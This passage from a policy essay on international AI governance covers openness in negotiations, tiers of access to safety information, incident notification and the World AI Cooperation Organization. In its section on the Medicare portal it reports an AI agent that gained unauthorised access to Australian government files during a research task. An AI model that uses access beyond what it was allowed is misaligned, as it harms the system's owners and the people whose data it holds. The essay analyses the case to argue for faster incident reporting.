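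Researchers could find these patterns because the IPCC keeps governments' comments and successive drafts. An AI body should do the same, but it could let governments comment without giving each of them a veto. For the first International AI Safety Report, national representatives could comment and record a dissent, while the chair had full editorial control. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) notes that the Irish representative objected to the report's "excessively negative" tone. Readers could see both the warning and the objection. The disadvantage is that a government that can only comment on a report has endorsed it much less than one that could have vetoed it.

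Pouget and colleagues recommended two reports: a broad, slow one under the UN that governments would help write, and a fast one on advanced AI by independent scientists. The UN instead let its scientific panel work without needing government approval. This is faster, but it loses some of the acceptance that the IPCC gains from its long meetings.

### The case for closed doors

Access for everyone can also make agreement harder. Stasavage (2004), in *Open-door or closed-door?*, analyses this problem with a game-theoretic model, which works roughly as follows:

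1. A representative bargains on behalf of people at home, who can't be sure that she shares their interests.
2. She knows more than they do about which compromise would serve them best.
3. If they can watch the bargaining, a tough position is a way to prove her loyalty, even when she knows that a softer one would get a better result.
4. If they see only the outcome, they can't tell which side gave way, so she gains less from posturing. But a disloyal representative also becomes harder to catch.

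For example, a delegate could accept a compromise worth 60 to her country, or demand everything and have a one-in-three chance of getting 90. The demand is worth only 30 on average. But if voters at home would see the compromise as a betrayal, she may still make the demand to keep her job.

Stasavage finds support for the model in disputes over public access to eighteenth-century parliaments and the EU's Council of Ministers. Fingleton and Raith reach a similar result in *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, where negotiators want to look skilful rather than loyal. When negotiations are public, less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively to hide their lack of skill.

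Both models assume an audience that the negotiator has to please. In an international organisation, that audience is her own government or the voters at home. A delegate from another member state has no say over her career. The argument is therefore strong against live broadcasts but much weaker against letting a small state into the room. The small state could still leak what it hears, and that risk grows with the number of people present.

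Closed bargaining can also hurt the states left out of it. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* examines trade disputes at the WTO, where the two sides first try to settle in private. Privacy makes a settlement more likely, but it also lets the two sides strike deals that hurt other members. Two leading AI states could do the same by agreeing on a test that their own companies pass and a third country's company fails.

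A compromise is to publish the decision and its reasons at once, but wait before publishing who argued for what. Members would get the full record immediately, and the public would get it after, say, two years. Delegates could then change their minds during the talks without the press reporting that they had backed down. A delay doesn't entirely remove the problem in Stasavage's model, because a delegate who expects voters to read the record eventually still has some reason to posture. A longer delay would weaken that reason, but it would also make it harder for voters to hold her to account.

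### Members, observers and the public

Member states, observers and the public need different kinds of access. Members have a right to see the documents and take part in decisions. Observers, such as non-member states or scientific associations, may attend meetings and perhaps speak, but can't vote or block consensus. The public sees what the organisation publishes.

Making an organisation transparent to one group doesn't make it transparent to others. In 1998, 96 civil society groups asked the WTO to publish its agendas, minutes and members' positions, according to G77's *Transparency of WTO decision-making ducked*. Other campaigners wanted the WTO to be transparent to its own member governments first. Publishing the minutes of formal meetings would have done little for governments missing from the informal green room meetings.

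*Explaining the Transnational Design of International Organizations* (Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues, 2014) is the broadest comparison of the access that international organisations give to outsiders such as campaign groups and companies. It covers the formal access rules of 298 bodies in 50 organisations from 1950 to 2010. Access grew in every policy area and world region. Organisations opened up most where they needed outsiders' expertise or services, and those with more democratic members were also more open. Concerns about national sovereignty kept others closed.

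These data cover rights of access, so they don't show whether outsiders changed any decisions. They still suggest that an AI institution would readily admit companies, because it needs their knowledge, but be slower to admit groups that can offer only criticism. A treaty could correct this by reserving observer places for consumer groups and independent researchers. It should also keep companies out of any meeting that small member states can't attend.

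### A minimum set of rules

An AI institution could adopt the following rules for ordinary decisions, such as adding a test. The time limits are estimates and would need adjusting in practice.

| Rule | Cost in speed |
|---|---|
| All members get notice and the draft, with changes marked, 30 days before a decision | 30 days |
| Small groups may draft, but the chair announces each meeting and its participants, and any member with a stated interest may join. All members get the resulting text seven days before the decision | None if the group finishes early; up to seven days if it changes the text at the end |
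| Members get a record of votes, objections and proposed wording within three days | None before the decision, though some delegates will be less frank |
| Each decision takes effect only with written reasons, including answers to the main objections | About three days |
| Any five members may request a review within 30 days and get an answer within 60 more. The decision normally stays in force | None, but up to 90 days of uncertainty |

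An ordinary decision would take at most about 40 days, not counting the time to write the first draft. Most of these steps would fit within the 60-day objection period for new tests. Large states will probably resist the second rule most, because it lets others into the room. Without it, members could follow all the other rules and still reach the real agreement in a green room.

Action against a dangerous model already in use can't wait 40 days. If the safety organ suspended such a model, all members should hear the same day and get written reasons within a week, without details that would help an attacker. The 90-day limit on a suspension would give the council enough time to follow the ordinary procedure before deciding whether to confirm the suspension.

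## Sharing safety information among members

When an institution warns its members about a dangerous model, somebody must decide which details to leave out. A member that sees only part of the evidence may suspect that others see more, so the sharing rules have to cover secrecy between members as well as towards the public.

### What the institution would know

An institution that tests models and investigates incidents would hold at least five kinds of information. The harm from sharing them differs a lot.

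| Information | Who gains from sharing | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | States that use the same model and can look for the same problem | The victim, if it has not yet closed the gap; the developer's reputation |
| Test results | Governments deciding whether to allow a model, above all those without testers | The developer's sales; the public, if results show criminals which model to use |
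| Security weaknesses | Defenders who can repair them | Anyone still using the unrepaired system |
| Model details, such as design and weights | Testers, who can examine the model more thoroughly | The developer, through theft; everyone, if a dangerous model gets loose |
| Inspection findings | Members that want to know whether others keep the rules | The inspected state, if inspectors saw unrelated military or commercial secrets |

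In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) looked at what information government testing bodies could safely share with each other. They saw little risk in sharing how a country set up its institute, which tests the institute runs, the software for running them and what counts as an incident. They expected more reluctance to share a model's design and techniques for drawing out its full abilities, because a rival could use both to build stronger AI.

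Deciding whether to share test results is harder. Sharing them saves duplicate work and informs countries that have no access to the model. But a company that volunteers for testing may stop if it knows that ten governments will read the results, and some results involve national security. Making testing a legal duty would mostly solve the problem of companies withdrawing, but not the security problem.

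The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. If each of 150 governments has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking a file, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78 percent. With five recipients, it is about 5 percent. The 1 percent figure is only an illustration, but an institution should probably treat anything it sends to all members as likely to leak.

### The test ban organisation shares its raw data

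The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has never entered into force, because 44 named states must ratify it first and several, including the United States and China, have not. Its monitoring system nevertheless operates, because a commission of all the signatory states runs it provisionally, with 340 staff from 92 countries, according to the CTBTO (2025), the treaty's organisation in Vienna.

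The monitoring stations detect shock waves in the ground, the sea and the air, and sample the air for radioactive material. The states that host the stations own and operate them, and send the measurements to the International Data Centre in Vienna. The treaty text on the CTBTO's website requires the centre to give all parties "equal, open, convenient and timely access" to all the raw and processed data it stores. The centre analyses the signals, but leaves each state to judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion. A country without seismologists gets the same data as the United States, and can ask for the centre's methods and for technical help.

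If the data look suspicious, a state can ask another for an explanation and must get one within 48 hours. It can also request an inspection, which 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council must approve. The head of the organisation has six hours after the request to inform the suspected state and 24 hours to inform all the others. After the visit, the inspected state has 48 hours to comment on the draft report and identify information unrelated to the inspection. The organisation takes this response into account where possible, attaches the comments and sends the report to every party. Nobody has yet used these inspection rules, which take effect only when the treaty enters into force.

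Such openness carries fairly little risk in monitoring nuclear tests, because a recording of a tremor reveals few trade secrets and doesn't help anyone build a bomb. The system is more vulnerable when data is being collected. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site, several Russian stations stopped transmitting for a time. Members had equal access to the archive, but they couldn't see data that had never reached it. States with their own satellites and sensors also have information that the shared files lack. An AI institution that relied on developers and national institutes for its evidence would have both problems.

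### The IAEA mostly shares conclusions

IAEA inspectors enter working nuclear plants, so they see far more that a state or company might want to hide. The IAEA's standard terms for safeguards agreements forbid it to pass what it learns to any state, organisation or person. It may give specific information to its Board of Governors and to staff who need it for their work, but only as much as the job requires. The Board may publish summaries if the states concerned agree. Older IAEA rules prohibit staff from revealing a commercial secret even to colleagues, unless the Director General has authorised those colleagues to receive it.

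National regulators also protect sensitive information. In the United States, a company can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to shield such information, but the NRC's rules require it to identify the document or passage and give full reasons. The NRC weighs the request against the country's duty to cooperate with the IAEA. An AI institution could copy this rule and require developers to justify each deletion instead of marking a whole file confidential.

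Much of what the Agency publishes consists of totals. For example, the IAEA (2025) reported that 86 states had the revised version of a protocol for countries with little nuclear material, and 13 had the original. These totals show how widely the rules apply, but not what inspectors found in any one country.

Few states would admit inspectors without confidentiality, but it makes the Agency's work hard for other governments to check. The FDD (2017), an American research institute, argued that the annual safeguards report no longer showed whether inspectors had met their own goals. The National Security Archive's *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say* (2015) objected that even an important document setting out the Agency's transparency policy was secret. Keeping such a policy secret is hard to defend, since a rule about who may read inspection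 files reveals nothing about a reactor.

Inspected states, by contrast, complain about leaks. In a letter to the Agency, the Permanent Mission of Iran protested that confidential reports for the Board regularly appeared in Western media before the Board had met. Strict confidentiality rules do not stop leaks when dozens of delegations have a document and some want it in the news.

### Air accident investigators publish the cause

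In civil aviation, the only purpose of an accident investigation under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may send representatives, so the manufacturer's home state can take part but doesn't normally lead.

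The investigators send a preliminary report within 30 days, then give the participating states 60 days to comment on the draft final report. They must publish the final report, within a year of the accident if possible. An authority that receives a recommendation for a change has 90 days to say what it will do. Cockpit recordings and witness statements get special protection, because pilots may say less if they expect their words to appear in a newspaper or in court.

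Publishing a safety lesson spreads it to airlines that no treaty body would think to contact, but does not guarantee that anyone acts in time. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, Boeing and the American regulator warned pilots within two weeks about the automatic system involved. The aircraft kept flying, and a second one crashed in Ethiopia the following March, killing 157. The final report on the first crash came out seven months after the second.

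Applying aviation's approach to all AI incidents would be a mistake. An account of how a sensor failed rarely helps a reader bring down another aircraft, but a full account of how an AI model gave dangerous help could let a reader repeat the request. An institution can often publish the cause of an AI incident, but it sometimes has to withhold the method.

### Three tiers of access

An AI institution could publish lessons, as accident investigators do, and give all members the same evidence simultaneously, as the test ban centre does. It could keep the small remainder of its information as confidential as the IAEA keeps its inspection files.

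| Tier | Recipients | Contents | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Which models passed or failed, causes of incidents, most weaknesses after repair | Incident summary within 30 days; full report within a year |
| All members | Every member at the same moment | Incident notices, scores, seriousness of a weakness, ways to reduce the risk, inspection reports | Same day if urgent; written reasons within a week |
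| Inspectors only | Named testers and inspectors, and the developer for its own model | Working attack methods, dangerous answers, weights and design details | Review every 90 days |

Information that nobody has classified should go to all members by default. Otherwise a cautious official could keep a file secret by never classifying it. Anyone who wants to move a file to the third tier should have to identify the passage and the harm that sharing it would cause, and members should get the rest of the file. Members should also get a list of the files in the third tier, with a neutral title for each, so that they know what to ask about.

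Adan and colleagues propose sorting countries into tiers, rather than information. Core members, those with an established safety institute, would vote and see all shared resources. Associate members would see a selection, and observers would join particular projects. Permanent posts in the secretariat would probably go to Britain and the United States. This could work for a voluntary group of testers, and it gives institutes with good security a reason to share their best methods. But in a treaty organisation it would deny results to the states that most need them, because a country without an institute can't run the tests itself.

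The third tier excludes all governments, however powerful. It needs one exception, because the developer's home government may have to see the details before it can order a repair. The institution should record each such disclosure and tell the other members that it happened.

### A failed biology test

Suppose testers find that a widely used model gives working help with a dangerous biological task. The duty officer puts the questions and answers in the third tier and gives the developer what it needs to fix the model. That evening, every member receives a notice with the model's name, the limit it breached, how serious the result is and the precautions that would help. The notice leaves out the task and the wording of the requests, so a leak would do little damage.

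Deciding when to issue the public notice is harder. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it within hours, and the institution can then name it. If anyone can download the weights, the developer cannot fix copies already downloaded, and a public warning would tell attackers which model to get. But without a warning, universities and companies hosting the model would not know about the danger. One solution is to contact the main hosting sites first and publish the name once they have removed the model, or after 14 days if they have not.

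The head of the safety organ could move a file to a more open tier, with written reasons and the agreement of two specialists. Moving information out of the members' reach should be harder, requiring a second signature from an official outside the safety organ, and the restriction should lapse after 30 days unless both officials renew it. The council should have no power over individual files, because the developer's home state may sit on it.

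A hacking method usually becomes safe to publish once everyone has patched the software, but biological instructions stay dangerous even after the developer has fixed the model. The 90-day review should therefore never release them automatically.

Any member, the developer, or a state whose facilities the file describes could appeal against a classification. Three specialists would read the file and decide within ten days. None could come from the developer's country or from the state that appealed. The file would stay in the more restricted tier until they decided, because nobody can take back a release, but an appeal could not delay the notice to members. The other governments would still have to trust three people who had read a file they had not. Choosing the panel by lot from a list that all members had approved would make that easier to accept.

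### What the safety institutes share

The closest existing arrangement is the network of national safety institutes, launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China was not among them. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) planned to work on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries. The passage on each area contains "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so even members have no right to one another's results.

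In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name as some national institutes had already done. The new name fits their joint tests, from which the institutes have learned more about measurement than about how dangerous any particular model is.

In the first exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general knowledge, ability in several languages and a tendency to invent claims about a text. Seemingly minor differences in method changed the results. Two governments that honestly share their scores for the same model could therefore still draw different conclusions unless they also share the details of their tests.

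A second exercise covered ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu, with more than 6,000 newly translated requests. These dealt with privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied between languages, and automated graders sometimes disagreed with human graders. A country whose main language nobody has tested can't assume that a model that passes in English will be safe for its citizens.

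The third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. The institutes used public benchmarks and focused on how to test agents properly, because the methods were still new.

States outside the network can read what it publishes, including these reports, and use free tools such as Britain's Inspect testing software, which helps countries that are building their own institutes. But they get no warning of a failed test until the institutes choose to publish it, and the network's mission statement does not require members to report incidents to anyone.

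### The Medicare portal

A 2026 incident in Australia shows why such a duty matters. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to files on a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI found the incident on 11 August and told the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

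The 84 days include two separate failures. For 54 days OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, and for another 30 it knew but did not tell Australia. OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

The message then went to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first looked at it almost 36 hours later, according to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay, but also said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

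A treaty could require a developer to inform its own government within 24 hours of finding signs of such an incident, and require that government to alert the affected state the same day. Each member would name an office staffed at all hours, to remove the mailbox problem. Australia would then have heard around 12 or 13 August, about four weeks earlier than it did. These rules would not have shortened the first 54 days, so developers would also need a duty to check promptly what their agents had done.

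States set a precedent in 1986 when, five months after the Chernobyl accident, they adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others "forthwith" of a nuclear accident that could affect them across a border, either directly or through the IAEA. Early notices will sometimes be wrong, so OpenAI had reason to check its facts, but it could have sent a short warning in August and corrected it later, much as accident investigators do with a preliminary report.

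### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to set up their own system for notifying each other of incidents. Before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US had proposed notifications for national security incidents, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. On 25 September the White House announced that the two countries would create a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

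Progress since then has been modest. In November Bessent still described the channel as something the two governments were establishing. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement included this. In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI in general terms, according to The Straits Times.

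The two governments also need to agree on what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the one in Australia would count under Triolo's test if it happened in China, but probably not under Chan's, since the agent took no patient data and the portal kept working. Triolo added that each country would first need a system requiring its own companies to report serious incidents.

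A channel between two rivals has advantages. Two governments can agree on a threshold faster than 150 can, and each has a strong reason to find out quickly whether an attack was deliberate. The United States and China are also home to most of the leading developers, so many serious incidents will start with a company in one of them.

But many of the victims will be in other countries. Neither Washington nor Beijing would have to tell Australia about a breach in Australia, or Kenya about a flaw in a model that Kenyan hospitals use. A third country could not use the direct line to raise an alarm, and it might never learn that the two governments had discussed a danger on its territory. They could also set a threshold for alerts that spares their own companies embarrassment. An institution could keep the direct line but require whoever sends an alert to also send a short version to any other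 affected state at once, and to all members within 24 hours. Washington and Beijing would probably want an exception for military incidents. Members could accept that more easily if it did not cover civilian systems in other countries.

### Checking a claim without seeing the secret

Much of the third tier exists because testers normally have to see a secret to check a claim about it. Arms control experts have tried to find ways to check such claims without revealing the secret. In the late 1990s, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment that would measure a nuclear warhead component behind a barrier and show inspectors only a green or red light. The owner had to be sure that the equipment would not reveal the design, and the inspectors had to be sure that the light would be correct. The three parties never used it in a real inspection.

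Researchers are working on similar methods for AI. One uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read:

1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of its model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. The institution does the same for its secret test questions.
2. Both sides load their files into the enclave, along with a testing program that each has inspected.
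3. The enclave runs the test and releases only the score, signed together with the two fingerprints.
4. Any member can check the signature. It shows which model took which test, but reveals neither the weights nor the questions.

The method is fast enough for large models because the chip runs them almost normally. Its weakness is physical security. In 2025 researchers showed that an attacker with physical access to a machine could defeat the protection in current Intel and AMD server chips with equipment costing less than $1,000. In an international inspection, the machine might be in a building owned by the developer or its government, the party the other members want to check. The institution would have to keep such machines on neutral premises or under joint guard.

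The other main approach is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. It doesn't require trust in the chip, but it is slow. A 2024 system called zkLLM, by Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang, could take up to 15 minutes to prove that one run of a model with 13 billion parameters was correct. At that rate, a test of 1,000 requests would take about ten days. Frontier models are much larger, but faster methods have appeared since.

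Both techniques prove only that a particular model got a particular score. A developer could submit a safe model and sell a different one, unless the institution also checked that the submitted model's fingerprint matched the one on the servers customers use. The developer could also train a second model without declaring it. Confirming a score doesn't show that the test was good, so somebody has to be free to dispute whether the questions were hard enough. For now, these methods could let members confirm some scores without opening the third tier, mainly where the developer cooperates. They could not have helped Australia learn of the Medicare breach any sooner, because OpenAI itself did not know about it until August.

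## The World AI Cooperation Organization measured against the principles

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the first intergovernmental organisation created only for AI, so its founding agreement is the first treaty against which the four principles can be tested. The agreement does well on equal voting but is much weaker on prioritising safety and on transparency. WAICO's independence depends heavily on how China behaves.

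### From proposal to ratification

The Chinese government proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). President Xi Jinping promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders that November. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) shows that China was still inviting others to join in June 2026. No country had formally announced by then that it would.

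On 16 July, 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai. Twelve were Asian and 10 African, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, and the others included Russia, Serbia, Brazil and Cuba. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (CCTV News, 2026, gives the full list). By 12 August, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, referred to 38 founding members.

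The agreement does not bind the founding members until they ratify it. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November in a one-sentence decision published by the state news agency Xinhua (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first founder to ratify and would keep working to get the organisation running, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026).

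The legislature's decision does not specify how many ratifications the agreement needs to enter into force. That number affects who will shape the organisation, since normally only states that have ratified a treaty can vote under it. If the council first met with 12 members, eight votes could be enough to adopt the rules of procedure and choose the head of the secretariat. The other 26 founders would join after the organisation's working practices had been established.

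### Equal votes in a council of all members

Russia's foreign ministry has published the agreement. Anna Sytnik's *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026), a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, summarizes its main clauses. Sytnik heads a Russian non-profit and sits on an expert council for the BRICS group. Russia is a founding member of WAICO, so her criticisms don't come from an opponent of the project. But the meaning of some clauses depends on a few words of the original, which a summary may not preserve.

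Any state may join, and each member has one vote in the council. The council tries to reach consensus and, if it can't, decides by a two-thirds majority. Sytnik does not specify whether this means two-thirds of all members or two-thirds of the votes cast. If all 38 founders are counted, 26 votes pass a decision and 13 block it, and an absence has the same effect as a vote against. If only votes cast are counted and 24 members vote, 16 votes pass a decision and nine block it.

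Under either version, China can't block a decision alone as long as most members vote. If all 38 voted, it would need 12 allies. Even if the seven BRICS members that signed (China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Iran) voted with five other signatories from the former Soviet Union (Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan), they would have 12 votes, one short of the 13 needed. These countries disagree about many things and may never vote together. The United States, by contrast, can veto some IMF decisions alone.

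Equal votes do not give members equal control over what they vote on. WAICO has only two permanent organs, the council and the secretariat. This helps small states in one respect, because there is no smaller board from which the council could exclude them. But no group of governments regularly supervises the secretariat between council meetings, so whoever runs it will probably have a lot of freedom over the agenda and the drafts.

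The agreement's rules for these posts are loose. Members must take account of the different regions of the world when they choose the council's chair and recruit the secretariat, but this requirement is hard to break. A requirement to rotate the chair among regions would be easy to check, but according to Sytnik, the agreement does not include one. A Chinese chair could therefore hand over to another Chinese chair if enough members agreed.

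### Shanghai, the depositary and the donors

Under the agreement, WAICO is "an independent intergovernmental international organization", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Its independence depends on whether it could make decisions and keep working if China objected or left, which the word "independent" does not guarantee.

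The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) could make decisions without China's support, because China has one vote and no veto. It would be harder for WAICO to continue its work if China left, because it would need a new building and new sponsors at the same time. Its headquarters are in Shanghai, and China has promised much of the practical help that attracts other members.

Basing WAICO in Shanghai also creates problems that a headquarters agreement would have to solve. China restricts the export of data it considers important, so the organisation would need an exemption to send its own files to members. It would also need unrestricted internet access and a guarantee that any member's delegate could get a visa. If WAICO wanted to test frontier models in Shanghai, American chip export controls could limit the equipment it could buy.

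Under the founding agreement, members settle disputes through consultations, without compulsory arbitration. A member whose delegate was denied a visa would have to persuade China to grant it, unless the headquarters agreement provided a stronger remedy. Adding arbitration would help, though the 1988 dispute over the Palestinian mission showed that a host can refuse to take part.

China is also the depositary, the government that keeps the original treaty, receives the ratifications and informs the other parties. The role is less important than it looks. The United States is the depositary of the UN Charter and the IAEA Statute, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a depositary to act impartially. A depositary has some influence when governments disagree over whether an applicant counts as a state, but if the applicant contests the depositary's position, the depositary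 should refer the question to the other parties or the organisation.

The funding rules are a more serious weakness. Members pay annual contributions. With the council's approval, WAICO may also accept gifts from governments, companies, individuals and others, and it can earn income from joint projects. According to Sytnik, the agreement sets no limit on the share of funding that one donor can provide and has no separate procedure for conflicts of interest.

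Suppose a cloud company offers to pay for a project on common data formats for hospital AI, and the project's first draft uses the company's own format. The council could accept the gift with 26 of 38 votes. The company's home government could vote, and the staff who drafted the standard could continue to depend on the company's money. The approval requirement is still a check, since 13 members could block the gift. It would work better if members knew what each donor had already given and on what conditions.

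### Safety as one aim among several

According to the foreign ministry's account of the agreement, WAICO should help AI develop "in a beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by RCC, a body of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists wider access to AI and the promotion of safe, ethical and trustworthy AI as separate objectives. Neither account mentions a rule that safety prevails when the aims conflict. On this evidence, WAICO has the weakest of the three forms of safety mandate, in which safety is listed as one aim among others.

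The organisation's functions make conflicts between its aims likely. They include harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Suppose a member offers the organisation a medical model whose weights anyone can download, and a university then finds that the model can also write working attack code. Wider access and support for open source are reasons to distribute the model, while safety is a reason to wait. The council would have to choose by consensus or a two-thirds vote, with no rule for which aim comes first.

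The council would also have no permanent scientific body to advise it on how serious the flaw was. Sytnik points out that the agreement creates no independent mechanism for technical expertise, although WAICO aims to help align AI rules and standards. Members could still form an expert committee later, but one created by a council decision would be easier to abolish than one protected by the treaty. The UN's scientific panel could supply general evidence on risk, but it would not test a particular model for WAICO.

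None of the functions described in these accounts would give WAICO the power to test models, inspect developers or suspend dangerous systems. It is therefore much closer to a standards and development agency than to an inspectorate like the IAEA. Its standards could still improve safety if members refused to buy models that didn't meet them.

The Russian news site Mail.ru describes WAICO's purposes as "exclusively" civilian. This limit keeps members from using the organisation to build weapons together, and it probably makes joining easier for governments that would never discuss their armed forces in Shanghai. But it also leaves out some of the most dangerous systems, a gap the UN's panel shares. An AI agent that a security company sells to find weaknesses in hospital networks would fall within WAICO's mandate, but the same agent used by a military hacking unit would not.

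### What members and the public can see

The public record of WAICO's founding is better than early reports of secrecy suggested. Russia published the agreement. Kazakhstan also posted it on a government website for public comment until 15 July, according to Mail.ru. The comment period ended the day before the signing, too late for comments to have much influence on a text that 29 countries were about to sign. Both member states published the text under their own practice, and the organisation itself may have no duty to publish anything comparable.

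The clearest example is that, by Sytnik's account, the agreement does not require a public register of the money WAICO receives. Members should learn of each voluntary gift because the council has to approve it, but a researcher or journalist could not work out how much of the budget came from one country or company. Even members might not know this if a gift went through a foundation.

Sytnik's summary mentions no right of members to see the secretariat's files, successive drafts or the reasons for decisions. A seat on the council should give each member the papers for its meetings, but it does not guarantee that a small state gets them 30 days in advance rather than on the morning of the vote. The council could add most of the missing rules to its rules of procedure, including deadlines for drafts and a public list of donors. These rules would be easier to adopt before the secretariat and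 its main donors get used to working without them.

### The case for WAICO

Supporters' case for WAICO starts with the many countries that earlier initiatives left out. Xi called it an answer to "the call of the Global South" when the Shanghai conference opened on 17 July. Kenya's public broadcaster, KBC, reported in *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the conference "every nation needs a seat at the table". Guterres called the organisation a natural development of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had proposed in 2023. His support gives WAICO some diplomatic standing, though it does not commit the UN's members.

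*人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper *Economic Daily* on China's ratification, argued that governance lagged behind the technology and that developing countries had far too little representation. China ratified in under four months. Speed matters for AI rules, but a host government that controls its own legislature can ratify much faster than most of the other founders.

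The strongest argument for WAICO is that it plans to offer practical help. The UN gives 193 states a place to discuss principles, but Sytnik notes that it does not distribute chips, cloud capacity or rights to models. WAICO plans to train specialists, run joint projects and match countries that need technology with those that can supply it. China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places, as well as AI application centres set up with regional groupings, and it will give 30 countries a weather warning system called MAZU.

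These promises are modest for a country the size of Brazil. If 100 countries shared the training places equally, each would get 50. But a ministry with one AI specialist would gain a great deal from 50 trained people, and a storm warning can save lives whichever country wrote the software. A government may reasonably accept this help even if it expects China to gain influence.

However, China made these promises outside the treaty. A country that voted against China in the council would keep all its membership rights, but it might worry about losing its training places. If WAICO ran the programmes from its own budget and under published criteria, members would have less reason to worry.

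### The case against, and how to test it

WAICO's founders make up about a fifth of the UN's members and include no G7 or EU country. WAICO therefore has no authority over American developers. It could affect Chinese developers, but mainly if China wanted to enforce WAICO's standards.

Even within BRICS, support is incomplete. India, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have stayed out. Sytnik notes that the declaration of the BRICS summit in Delhi on 12 September welcomed the Shanghai conference but did not mention WAICO. India hosted its own AI summit in February and wants to speak for developing countries itself. Sytnik thinks India might join if WAICO gave members real influence over decisions, and that the question could come up when China chairs BRICS in 2027. Outside BRICS, Bangladesh has chosen to be an observer, and Singapore was still considering its invitation in September.

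Critics also expect WAICO to spread Chinese technical standards. Sytnik describes it as continuing China's long policy of proposing standards, creating technical committees, placing its experts in standards bodies and writing its national requirements into contracts and aid programmes. A member that trains its engineers on Chinese software and connects its hospitals to a Chinese cloud may find it expensive to switch later, even if nobody forces it to stay. Sytnik also wonders whether China might use the organisation as a bargaining chip in its talks with the United States.

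This account of China's motives is plausible, and other large states also promote their companies' standards abroad. But it is still a prediction, as is the supporters' claim that WAICO will share power and technology fairly. The treaty makes Chinese dominance possible through the secretariat and the budget, but it gives China no legal right to it. The organisation's first years should produce evidence on both predictions.

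| Prediction | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| China will control the secretariat | Nationality of the first head and senior staff; who writes the drafts |
| Members will be able to overrule China | A recorded vote that China loses and then respects |
| WAICO will mainly spread Chinese standards | Share of standards that start as Chinese proposals, and how much the council changes them |
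| Poorer members will gain lasting skills | Projects that local staff still run after Chinese funding ends; who owns the results |

A single lost vote would be informative only if China cared about the issue. Deciding by consensus would also make the evidence harder to interpret, because a proposal that China opposed might never reach a vote.

### The earlier case of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

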